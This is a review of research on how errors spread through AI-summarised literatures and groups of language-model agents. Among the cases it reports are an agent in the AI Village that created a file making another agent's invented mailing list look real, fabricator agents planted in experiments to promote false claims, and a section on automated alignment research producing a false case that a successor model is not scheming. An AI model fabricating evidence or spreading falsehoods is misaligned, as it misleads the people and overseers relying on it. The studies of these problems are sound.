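Many scientific questions have more than two possible answers. If careful authors made different mistakes, only the copied papers would support the AI's answer. The correct answer would then be the most common one as long as *s* stayed below *q*/(1 + *q*), which is 44% when *q* is 0.8. Treating these questions as yes-or-no therefore makes the literature look slightly more fragile than it is. The model hardly fits broadened claims, because a trial of a sleep extract in older women, for example, neither supports nor contradicts a claim about young men and so can't be counted for either answer.

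The limit is sharp only when the summary covers a very large number of papers. Suppose an AI search tool picks 11 papers at random from a literature in which 30% of papers copy a wrong answer. That is below the limit, but the majority of the 11 will be right only about 66% of the time. If half of the literature copies the wrong answer, the majority will still be right about 25% of the time. For a tool like this, any copying makes the summary less reliable, and its reliability falls gradually as copying increases.

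Majority counting is also a crude way to review evidence. Kuhle notes that a summary biased towards the AI's own answer would go wrong sooner than the formula predicts. But a good summary could stay accurate for longer, because it would give more weight to one large trial than to ten papers that repeat a claim. If it counted only papers with their own data, those ten papers would have no weight. In the β amyloid literature that Greenberg studied, this rule would have left four papers in favour of the claim and six against it, a far more accurate picture than the citations gave.

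The model's most doubtful assumption is probably that careful papers are independent. Laboratories may use the same faulty test or the same unsuitable patients, so their papers can all be wrong together even when no AI is involved. Careful authors may also read the AI's summary before they begin and design a study that is more likely to confirm it.

Authors use more than one AI, however. Suppose 60% of papers copy their answers from AI, half from one model and half from another. If only one model is wrong, 62% of papers still give the right answer, so the summary fails only when both models are wrong. When each model is wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, but on about 4.5% if the errors are as correlated as in Kohli's experiment.

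The model also assumes that the AI's answer stays the same as the literature develops and that the share of authors who copy is fixed. Kuhle acknowledges that this share would depend on incentives. If an AI summarised research perfectly, few people would have a reason to do more research, so independent work would need a reward that copying does not earn.

### Would scientists do better to share less?

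A community might share fewer errors if its members knew less about each other's work. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a community can benefit when its members know less in this way. In Zollman's simulation, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is better. They use the one that looks better so far, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

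An unlucky series of results can make the better method look worse. If all the scientists see those results at once, they may all abandon the method, and nobody will produce the data that would show it is better. If scientists have fewer contacts, some will miss the bad results and keep using the method. The less connected communities were therefore more reliable in some conditions, but they took longer to find the right answer.

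Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2015) showed that the benefit of less communication in these simulations occurs mainly when the problem is hard, for example because there are few scientists, their studies are small, or the methods are almost equally good. They argue against advising real scientists to communicate less. Zollman (*Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, 2012) likewise found that more contact can help a group agree on the truth, though not always.

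Zollman's results do not transfer directly to AI summaries. His scientists share honest data but may stop collecting it too soon, whereas Kuhle's copying authors share a conclusion with no data behind it. Cutting contact between scientists would not remove the copying authors' papers from the literature, although it might help if careful authors finished their own analysis before reading the AI's answer.

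A newer simulation suggests that what people share can matter as much as how much they share. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) had 16 simulated scientists compare two historical theories of burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a substance loses mass when it burns because something escapes from it, while according to the oxygen theory, it gains mass. Half of the scientists observed only changes in mass. The other half observed only the uptake of gas, for which both theories predicted the same value.

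When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Deferring to others' conclusions worked here because the mass observers had good evidence for theirs, but in Kuhle's literature it would spread the AI's mistake.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) examines another kind of sharing, in which scientists copy whatever seems to work best. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists. The simulated world had regions with real patterns, surrounded by noise. Each scientist sampled this world and fitted a small neural network to the data as a theory. Scientists also exchanged data and sometimes replaced part of their own theory with part of someone else's. Louis and Dubova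 varied how strongly the scientists preferred theories that looked successful.

The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova could also test it against the whole simulated world. Even when nobody copied anyone, the theories performed worse in this test than on the scientists' own data, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. It was larger still when the scientists strongly preferred theories that looked successful.

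That preference improved the worst quarter of theories, whose median error was 114 in communities with a strong preference, compared with 168 in those with none. But it made the best quarter worse. Even in communities that were good at recognising the better theories, the best quarter had a median error of 88, compared with 68 in communities with no preference. Scientists who all copied the current favourite no longer explored enough to find something better.

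Louis and Dubova then used software to find the settings that made theories look most successful. The final settings ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success, but only at the 32nd for actual success. A community that adjusted its habits to what seemed to work would have done worse than most communities with random settings.

The simulation contains no AI summary, and all the scientists in a run follow the same strategy, unlike real researchers, so its relevance to AI summaries is an inference. A shared summary shows everyone at once which theory is doing best, which could strengthen the habit of copying the favourite. Unlike the authors Kuhle describes, these scientists all collect data, so the results suggest that original research alone does not protect a community from false beliefs if everyone interprets it through the same theory.

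### Copies that look like replications

*AI scientist* systems are programs that search a literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and write papers. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, describes how their output could make a weak claim look well established:

1. An AI system publishes a claim based on a selective set of earlier papers.
2. Another system finds this publication and cites it as evidence.
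3. The claim appears again in the new paper, where readers take it for a confirmation, although nobody has done another experiment.

Chauhan calls this *replication laundering*. In a related problem, *ghost evidence accumulation*, several systems draw on the same biased literature and reach the same false conclusion, and later systems cite their results as independent findings. Each paper may accurately report what its system found, so a reviewer who reads the papers one at a time will see nothing wrong. In Kuhle's terms, all these papers belong to the copied share.

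The bias can begin with human scientists, who publish successful experiments more often than failed ones. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication by several laboratories found little evidence for it. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could propose a new treatment based on the theory, with real citations and no hallucinations.

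About 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear to be successful, but only 36% of the findings in a well-known sample of 100 studies replicated. Chauhan uses this gap of 56 percentage points to estimate the size of the bias in the field, then suggests that biases in retrieval, writing and automated review could multiply such a distortion by 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.2. These three factors are rounded guesses based on related research, not measurements of an AI scientist system, so the result shows only that small biases in the same direction compound.

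Selective publication also undermines Kuhle's assumption that most careful papers are right. Suppose 100 laboratories test an effect that does not exist, and 90 correctly find nothing. If all ten mistaken laboratories publish but only nine of the other 90 do, the literature contains ten papers for the effect and nine against it. A faithful summary would report that the effect is real, even though nobody copied an AI and each laboratory had a 90% chance of being right.

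Retracting the mistaken papers would help only if the summariser accounted for the retractions. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

Chauhan admits that the evidence for replication laundering is still structural rather than direct. The conditions for it exist, including invented references in published papers and AI systems that search the literature, but Chauhan identifies no claim that has gone through all three steps. Tracing one would require a record of which papers an AI produced and what evidence each used.

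### Ten safety studies with one assumption

Shared errors could be especially dangerous in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One plan is for AI agents to do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could produce a convincing but false case for safety even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

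In one thought experiment, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the reviewers begin by thinking the successor is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the risk to about 0.1%. Now suppose that there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the risk remains 50%. The overall risk is then

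0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times as high, although the papers have not changed. In Kuhle's model, copied papers give a wrong answer, and someone who checked one of them properly would find the mistake. Here each paper may be correct on its own, and the error comes from combining them as if they were independent, so checking them one by one will not reveal it.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief in an ether that carried light. They expect AI agents to make the problem worse because copies of one model share the same training, and because agents can produce more papers than anyone can compare. Human reviewers may add other blind spots. The argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how correlated the work of real research agents is.

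Later experiments exposed the mistake about the ether in physics, but an overconfident assessment in alignment research could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Reviewers could combine the evidence more easily by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose those papers, the reviewers would have to trust its judgment about which ones mattered.

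## False beliefs in groups of language-model agents

The team that invented bixonimania could see where the claim turned up, but not who read it or why anyone accepted it. Researchers can see much more with a group of *language-model agents*, which are language models set up to act over many steps, for example by searching, writing and exchanging messages. They can plant a false claim, read every message about it, ask each agent after every round whether the claim is true, and then rerun the group with one thing changed. In these experiments, an agent "believes" a claim if it answers that the claim is true.

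The groups also matter in their own right, because AI agents now do part of the research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that the systems pass intermediate results from step to step, so an unsupported claim from an early step can become a premise in a later one.

An incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, shows how easily false beliefs can spread among agents. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a mailing list. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" in the shared folder instead of replying that no list existed. The file made the invented list look real. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes the case, recommends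 labelling every shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on.

### How a claim enters a shared memory

Some software gives a team of agents a shared memory, a store of statements that all of them can read and add to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how false statements get into such a store. Each run had six agents and six rounds, and each round went as follows:

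1. An agent receives any source documents meant for it and reads what is already in the memory.
2. It proposes claims of one sentence each, and lists the documents and earlier statements they rest on.
3. An admission rule decides whether to admit each claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain.
4. From the next round on, every agent can read the admitted claims.

At the end, another copy of the model answered a question using only the memory. Li and colleagues wrote all the scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. In one scenario, two agents read in the same round conflicting claims that a county board had appointed Petra Kyle and that it had appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent received an official record confirming Kyle. The team ran 100 such scenarios with each of four models: Claude Opus 5 and three small open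 models.

In all but two runs, the first false claim entered the memory in round one or two. This probably reflects when the researchers handed out the false documents more than any haste by the agents. Each group then had at least four rounds in which it could have corrected the mistake, but all 1,695 false claims admitted by the rules stayed in the memory. The memory had functions for contesting, demoting and replacing a statement, but none of the admission rules used them, so Li and colleagues call correction "untested rather than absent".

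The rules differed mainly in what they counted as good evidence. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Rule | Admits a claim if | Final answer false | Final answer right, where the scenario had a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | An agent proposes it | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| AI judge | A copy of the same model approves it | 19–45% | 40–78% |
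| Independent sources | Two sources support it, counting near-identical texts as one | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source type | A recent official source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The last rule, which appears to work best, relies on the labels being honest. When the researchers gave one agent a false claim and a reworded copy of it, the rule kept both out when the copy was labelled as web text. Once they labelled the copy as an official register document, 70% of the final answers were false. The independent-sources rule stopped word-for-word copies but not reworded ones, which led to false answers in 68% of runs. It also kept out so many true claims that the final answer was usually "unknown".

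Li and colleagues also tested a version of this rule with perfect information about which documents were copies, which no real system could have. It blocked every copied falsehood, but when a false claim had a second, independent source, it admitted the claim in 19 of 20 runs. A group can therefore use records of where claims come from to count its separate sources, but not to determine whether those sources are right. Such records do help with finding errors afterwards. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse at spotting corrupted claims in a research report when it could not see the record of the work behind it.

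If the memory held one false claim and no true one on the same point, the final answer repeated the false claim 97 to 99% of the time. The model was instructed to use only the memory, so this rate is less alarming than it sounds. The more useful result is that when the memory also held a true claim, only 15% of 160 answers gave the false version alone, although another 29% gave both. The reviews in the β amyloid literature had left out this kind of competing claim. A true claim helped less when there were three or more false ones beside it, but there were only 24 such cases.

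Li and colleagues tested whether agents make the problem worse by reading the memory and repeating its contents. When Claude Opus 5's agents could not read the memory, they proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, so most of their earlier proposals had repeated what was already there. But the number of false claims admitted over 60 runs barely changed, from 28 to 27, because the source documents had already supplied them. These runs used the rule that admits every claim. Nobody has tested whether repetition would help a false claim pass a rule that counts supporters, where it should matter most.

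### A false memory shared by a group

The *Mandela effect* is a false memory shared by many people. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce something similar in groups of six agents. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote an invented claim. The other five, which the researchers call honest, each had to decide whether to accept it, reject it or remain uncertain.

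The 540 claims were all about things that do not exist, from the ordinary (a seventh member of the pop group IVE) to the impossible (a largest prime number). The agents shared a small simulated web, which at first contained only real background pages that did not mention the invented thing. The fabricator began by publishing an article. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched this web, read its neighbours' messages, stated its view and updated a private memory. Honest agents that accepted the claim also published articles supporting it.

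When the models answered on their own, they accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds in a group, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. In these main runs the fabricator used the same model as everyone else, so a more capable group also faced a more capable liar. A second experiment, with 100 of the claims, gave the fabricator's role to the small model Qwen3-8B each time. The table shows results for groups in which all agents could message each other:

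| Honest agents | Accepted alone | Accepted with a fabricator of the same model | Accepted with Qwen3-8B as fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

Claude Opus 5 seems to have been hard to fool but good at fooling other models, which the main result does not show. Accepting the plausible claims was also somewhat reasonable. Training data cannot show whether a band has gained a member since training ended, and the search results contained articles reporting that it had and none denying it. The impossible claims could not be defended this way, yet the Qwen models accepted 82% of them on average.

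Yu and colleagues then varied which sources of information the agents had, using Qwen3-8B. Agents that could only search the web for published articles accepted 85% of the claims, as many as agents with all the sources. Those that could only exchange messages with neighbours accepted 27.5%, and those with only private memory accepted 6.6%. When only the fabricator could publish, acceptance was still 83%, so the honest agents' own articles made little difference. As in the shared-memory study, the original source had already reached every agent, so repetition could add little. Repetition could matter much more in a real field with thousands of readers, most of whom never see the original source.

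To see how long the beliefs lasted, the researchers silenced the fabricator in round five and let the others continue to round ten. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The test covered only two small models and a few rounds. The fabricator's articles also stayed online throughout, so the situation resembles that of a false paper that nobody has retracted, though its author has left the field.

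### Which countermeasures worked

Yu and colleagues tried four countermeasures with Qwen3-8B. Two applied from the start, and two began in round six, after the fabricator had gone silent:

| Countermeasure | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Remind agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
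| Publish articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Send a correction to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The official label probably failed because the official pages did not mention the invention and so could not contradict it. The reminder failed for a similar reason, since even an agent that judged the evidence carefully would have found only articles that supported the invention. Both measures that worked added new evidence. The direct correction did better than the refutation articles, which had to compete with the fabricator's articles for the three places in each agent's search results.

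Both successful measures work only if someone knows early enough that the claim is false. Some people in Greenberg's field had contrary data but no way to send it to every reader. Even after the direct correction, more than a quarter of the agents still believed in something that did not exist.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI agents that search the web and write research reports by planting credible-looking documents with a false conclusion. Defences applied before and after the research reduced how often the agents adopted the conclusion, but did not stop them. Another option is to have the agents themselves object early. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), which compared agents' private answers with their public statements after a few members of the group had repeated a false claim, says that testing this would take few resources but has not yet been done.

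### Does it matter who talks to whom?

The titles of two papers from October 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) argues that the pattern of connections between agents has almost no effect on what a group ends up believing. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) argue that assessing such a group's safety requires mapping its connections.

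Dhayalkar tested whether language models follow a classical theory of opinions, in which people repeatedly move to a weighted average of their own view and their neighbours'. In the standard version, a group ends up at the average of its starting opinions, and the connections between its members determine how fast it gets there. Dhayalkar told a model what probability it had supposedly assigned to a claim, showed it another agent's probability, and recorded its new one. Over 73,080 such measurements, the models often departed from this averaging rule. When the two probabilities clearly differed, 5 to 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's view.

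The models also tended to drift up or down whatever the other agent thought. If each round shifts a group's average belief *m* by a small amount *b*, then after *T* rounds the average is

*m* + *Tb*

until it reaches 0 or 1. A group that starts at 30% and gains two percentage points a round will be at 90% after 30 rounds, without any new evidence. Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks, and groups of four of the eight models ended up believing false claims. How well connected the network was explained none of the differences in final belief. In smaller groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

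Passaro and colleagues used the *naming game*, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same word from two options, such as "she" and "he". Neither word is correct. The researchers compared fully connected groups, in which any two agents could meet, with sparser networks, some with *hubs* (agents with many connections).

| | Dhayalkar | Passaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 |
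| Task | Rate how likely a claim is to be true | Choose the same word as a partner |
| Right answer | Yes, for three of the four claims in the group runs | No |
| Size of groups | 12 real agents, or 10,000 simulated ones | 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents |
| What they measured | Mainly the average belief at the end | The speed of agreement, the winning word, and how many stubborn agents could overturn it |

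The only outcome both measured was where the group ends up, and their results on it are close. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o's groups nearly always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet, but on "he" in most runs when each agent had only four neighbours.

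Passaro and colleagues found much larger effects on questions that Dhayalkar's headline result does not address. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest network. On the network with the biggest hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. In Dhayalkar's simulations, by contrast, agents who stubbornly held to the true answer made up as much as 10% of the group, but they shifted the average belief by no more than 15 percentage points and mostly prevented agreement. A choice of word, which has no right answer, is presumably easier to overturn than a claim on which the model already leans one way.

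In other experiments, the outcome depended on both the network and the model. In Yu and colleagues' groups, most models accepted about as many false claims however they were connected, but Claude Opus 5 accepted 47% when everyone was connected and 34% when the group was split into two communities. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 108 discussions of topics such as abortion. All the agents with a view ended on the same side in 21 of 36 runs when everyone was connected, but in 12 of 36 on one of the sparser networks. The model mattered at least as much, since full agreement occurred only with Llama and Mistral, never with Qwen. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) likewise concludes that neither the network nor the model alone explains the outcome.

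The most likely interpretation is that the model's own leaning decides how agents answer most true-or-false questions, while connections between agents affect how fast a belief spreads and how easily a few agents can change it. This does not refute Zollman's theory of scientific networks, because the agents in these two studies collected no data. In his theory, connections mattered because they determined who kept collecting data.

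### How many messages agents read, and how the claim is worded

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, first examined the number of messages each agent reads rather than the model's leaning. Before running any groups, Fukushima registered a prediction, based on tests of single agents using Llama 3.1 8B, that a group of 32 could not settle on a wrong answer if its members read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 other agents' messages.

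Contrary to the prediction, the right answer won less than half the time from every starting point, over 1,414 runs on four false claims about climate. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the right answer, it won only 28 to 45% of runs. Reading fewer messages helped a little. It reduced the share of groups settling on the wrong answer from 98% to 75% among those that started mostly wrong.

Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims. Before reading any messages, a model leans towards one answer, and how strongly it leans varies by claim. The prediction had used the average leaning for 17 other claims, which corresponds to a 72% chance of a right answer. For the four claims in the experiment, the chance was only 54 to 63%. Messages that affirmed a claim also carried more weight with this model than messages that denied it. With the weights Fukushima measured for an agent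 reading twelve messages, six on each side, the chance of a right answer falls to roughly 31 to 40% for the four claims, so an evenly divided discussion pushes the group towards the falsehood.

The four claims were false. To find out whether the model favoured falsehoods or just agreement, Fukushima rewrote each claim to state the opposite. The groups again agreed with the statement they were given, which was now true, and 98 to 100% of agents ended up right, compared with 0 to 43% with the original wording. A group that agrees on a true statement may therefore be no better at finding the truth than one that agrees on a false one, and only a test with both wordings can show whether it is.

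Not all models show the bias. Groups using another model of the same size, Qwen3 8B, did not simply follow the wording, and measurements on single agents correctly predicted the groups' behaviour in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima did not detect the bias in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but tested only single agents. Dhayalkar also found that wording mattered. For one small model, the average final belief was 30% when agents stated their views assertively and 61% when they hedged.

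### What does not carry over to people

Each run of Yu and colleagues' experiment concerned a single claim, so the honest agents had no chance to learn that the fabricator was unreliable. Scientists have reputations, and one who kept announcing discoveries that nobody else could find would soon lose readers. But reputation can also protect a famous scientist's errors.

Scientists can also look for evidence outside the group, whereas the agents in these experiments had only their training, one another's messages and the material the researchers supplied.

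Perhaps the most important difference is that most of these groups consisted of copies of one model. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by having groups of 48 agents judge statements about medicines. When all the agents used one model with the same role, they agreed completely before they communicated. Giving them different roles, such as "chemist" or "mathematician", made individual agents change their answers more often but had no significant effect on how much the group's agreement changed. Groups that included models with additional training in fields such as medicine or chemistry started with only about 70% agreement, and their agreement changed much more. The network connecting the agents made a smaller difference. All these models came from the Llama 3 family, so they were still far more alike than a real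 chemist and a real mathematician. Savcisens and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about human behaviour.

Agents also take their aims from their instructions, so editing a sentence can change the aims of a whole group, which isn't possible with a scientific field. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), groups of AI agents ended up less polarised when the researchers asked them to find the group's likely consensus (0.36 on the study's scale) than when the researchers asked for each agent's own opinion (0.57).

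Research groups will increasingly contain both people and agents, and each can influence the other. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) had mixed groups play a game in which they described things together. When one member in eight was an AI agent, the group agreed more strongly than an all-human one, and the agents adapted to the people. Once agents made up a third of the group, the people moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them. The game measured how people worded their descriptions, not whether they accepted false claims.

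## Safeguards tested on readers and on shared records

Yu and colleagues could send their agents a correction because they knew which claim was false. People who design safeguards for readers of AI output rarely know that in advance, so they can only help readers judge when to be suspicious or make the output easier to check. A good safeguard leads readers to accept less wrong output without rejecting more correct output, so a trial needs to measure both effects.

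### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi and colleagues found in a 2025 trial that AI errors in three of six cases lowered doctors' diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. They then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In this study, 72 doctors with AI training each diagnosed six patients from written descriptions and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

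Half of the trial's design was a *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people's choices without restricting them. The researchers randomly assigned some of the doctors to see it alongside the recommendations, while the others saw the recommendations alone. It had two parts:

- a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, so that doctors would expect some mistakes
- a score and a coloured light for the case at hand, based on the average rating by three models from different families

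According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time and the models rate a recommendation at 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the doctor sees a red light.

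Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the drop that wrong advice caused in the 2025 trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. The abstract does not report separate results for wrong and correct advice, or how much time the nudge took, and both matter for its use in a clinic. The same average could come from very different effects:

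| | If the nudge leaves use of correct advice unchanged | If it also makes doctors doubt correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Change on cases with wrong advice | +15.2 points | +19.2 points |
| Change on cases with correct advice | 0 | −4 points |
| Average when half the advice is wrong, as in the trial | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| Average when 5% of the advice is wrong | +0.8 points | −2.8 points |

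The numbers in the last column are invented, but they illustrate how a nudge could succeed in a trial where the advice is often wrong and still do harm in a hospital where the advice is nearly always right.

The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would elsewhere, because the researchers had planted the errors and the three models had a fair chance of recognising them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, Claude and Gemini may make the same one and rate the advice highly. Kim and colleagues saw this happen when models marked each other's answers. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the reminder.

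### Links to sources

A link allows readers to check an answer for themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which the researchers had made wrong half the time. Some answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

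| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with answers that had no links or explanation more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Without an explanation, links made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Explanations made people agree more often whether or not the answer was right.

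The benefit was modest, though. Even with links and no explanation, about two thirds of people accepted a wrong answer. Links also added about half a minute to the time people spent on a wrong answer, and 11 seconds to the time they spent on a right one.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who opened links may simply have been more careful. Readers seem to open links even less often in ordinary use. Among the chatbots tested in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time.

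The links in the Theta experiment tended to lead to accurate pages, so a reader who opened one could often see that a wrong answer was wrong. But a source can also seem to confirm a mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with 46 doctors who work in dermatology, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could then change the original answer.

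CORA helped overall, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers the 219 decisions in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the doctor switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

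The doctors had some reason to give weight to a supportive source, because in these decisions CORA was right 84% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 67% of the time when none did. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right 171 times out of 219 instead of 141. Like the participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, they would have done better by relying on the AI more. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

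All of CORA's answers came with citations, so the study doesn't show what effect the citations had. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The numbers in the bottom row are also small.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of the evidence, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. A link exposes a mistake if the reader opens it and sees that the page contradicts the answer, but it makes the mistake look more authoritative if the reader doesn't open it or skims a page that seems to agree. A reader checking in a hurry could accept the broadened claim about the sleep extract, because the cited trial is real and its result is favourable.

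### Confidence scores and highlighted words

An AI system can also display its confidence in an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some people also saw a confidence label or percentage, a list of sources, or sources with wording that expressed confidence or doubt.

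On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated the chatbot's wrong answers 3.63 on average and its right answers 3.78. The indicators changed people's trust in the chatbot only slightly, and the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the wrong dose.

People disagree about what a confidence score means, which is part of the difficulty. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users beforehand. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

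Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured what people do with such signals. They gave 400 people two hard logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. A control group saw ordinary advice. The other three groups saw altered versions:

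| Change to the advice | Logic puzzles | Jars |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence reminding people to verify it | People followed less wrong advice and more right advice | People gave the advice less weight, with no clear gain in judgment |
| Red or pink highlighting on words the model was unsure of | They followed less wrong advice, and perhaps less right advice | They were less willing to adopt good advice in full |
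| Reasoning that implies the answer without stating it | They followed less wrong advice, and perhaps less right advice | They resisted bad advice better but, on one measure, also used less good advice |

"Perhaps" in the table marks decreases that could have been due to chance. The plain reminder did best, but only on the puzzles. Bo and colleagues doubt it would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning they see on every answer. They also found that people's confidence sometimes rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

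Highlighting did worse in a later trial. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also search the web or open links. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each reasoning step, and one saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

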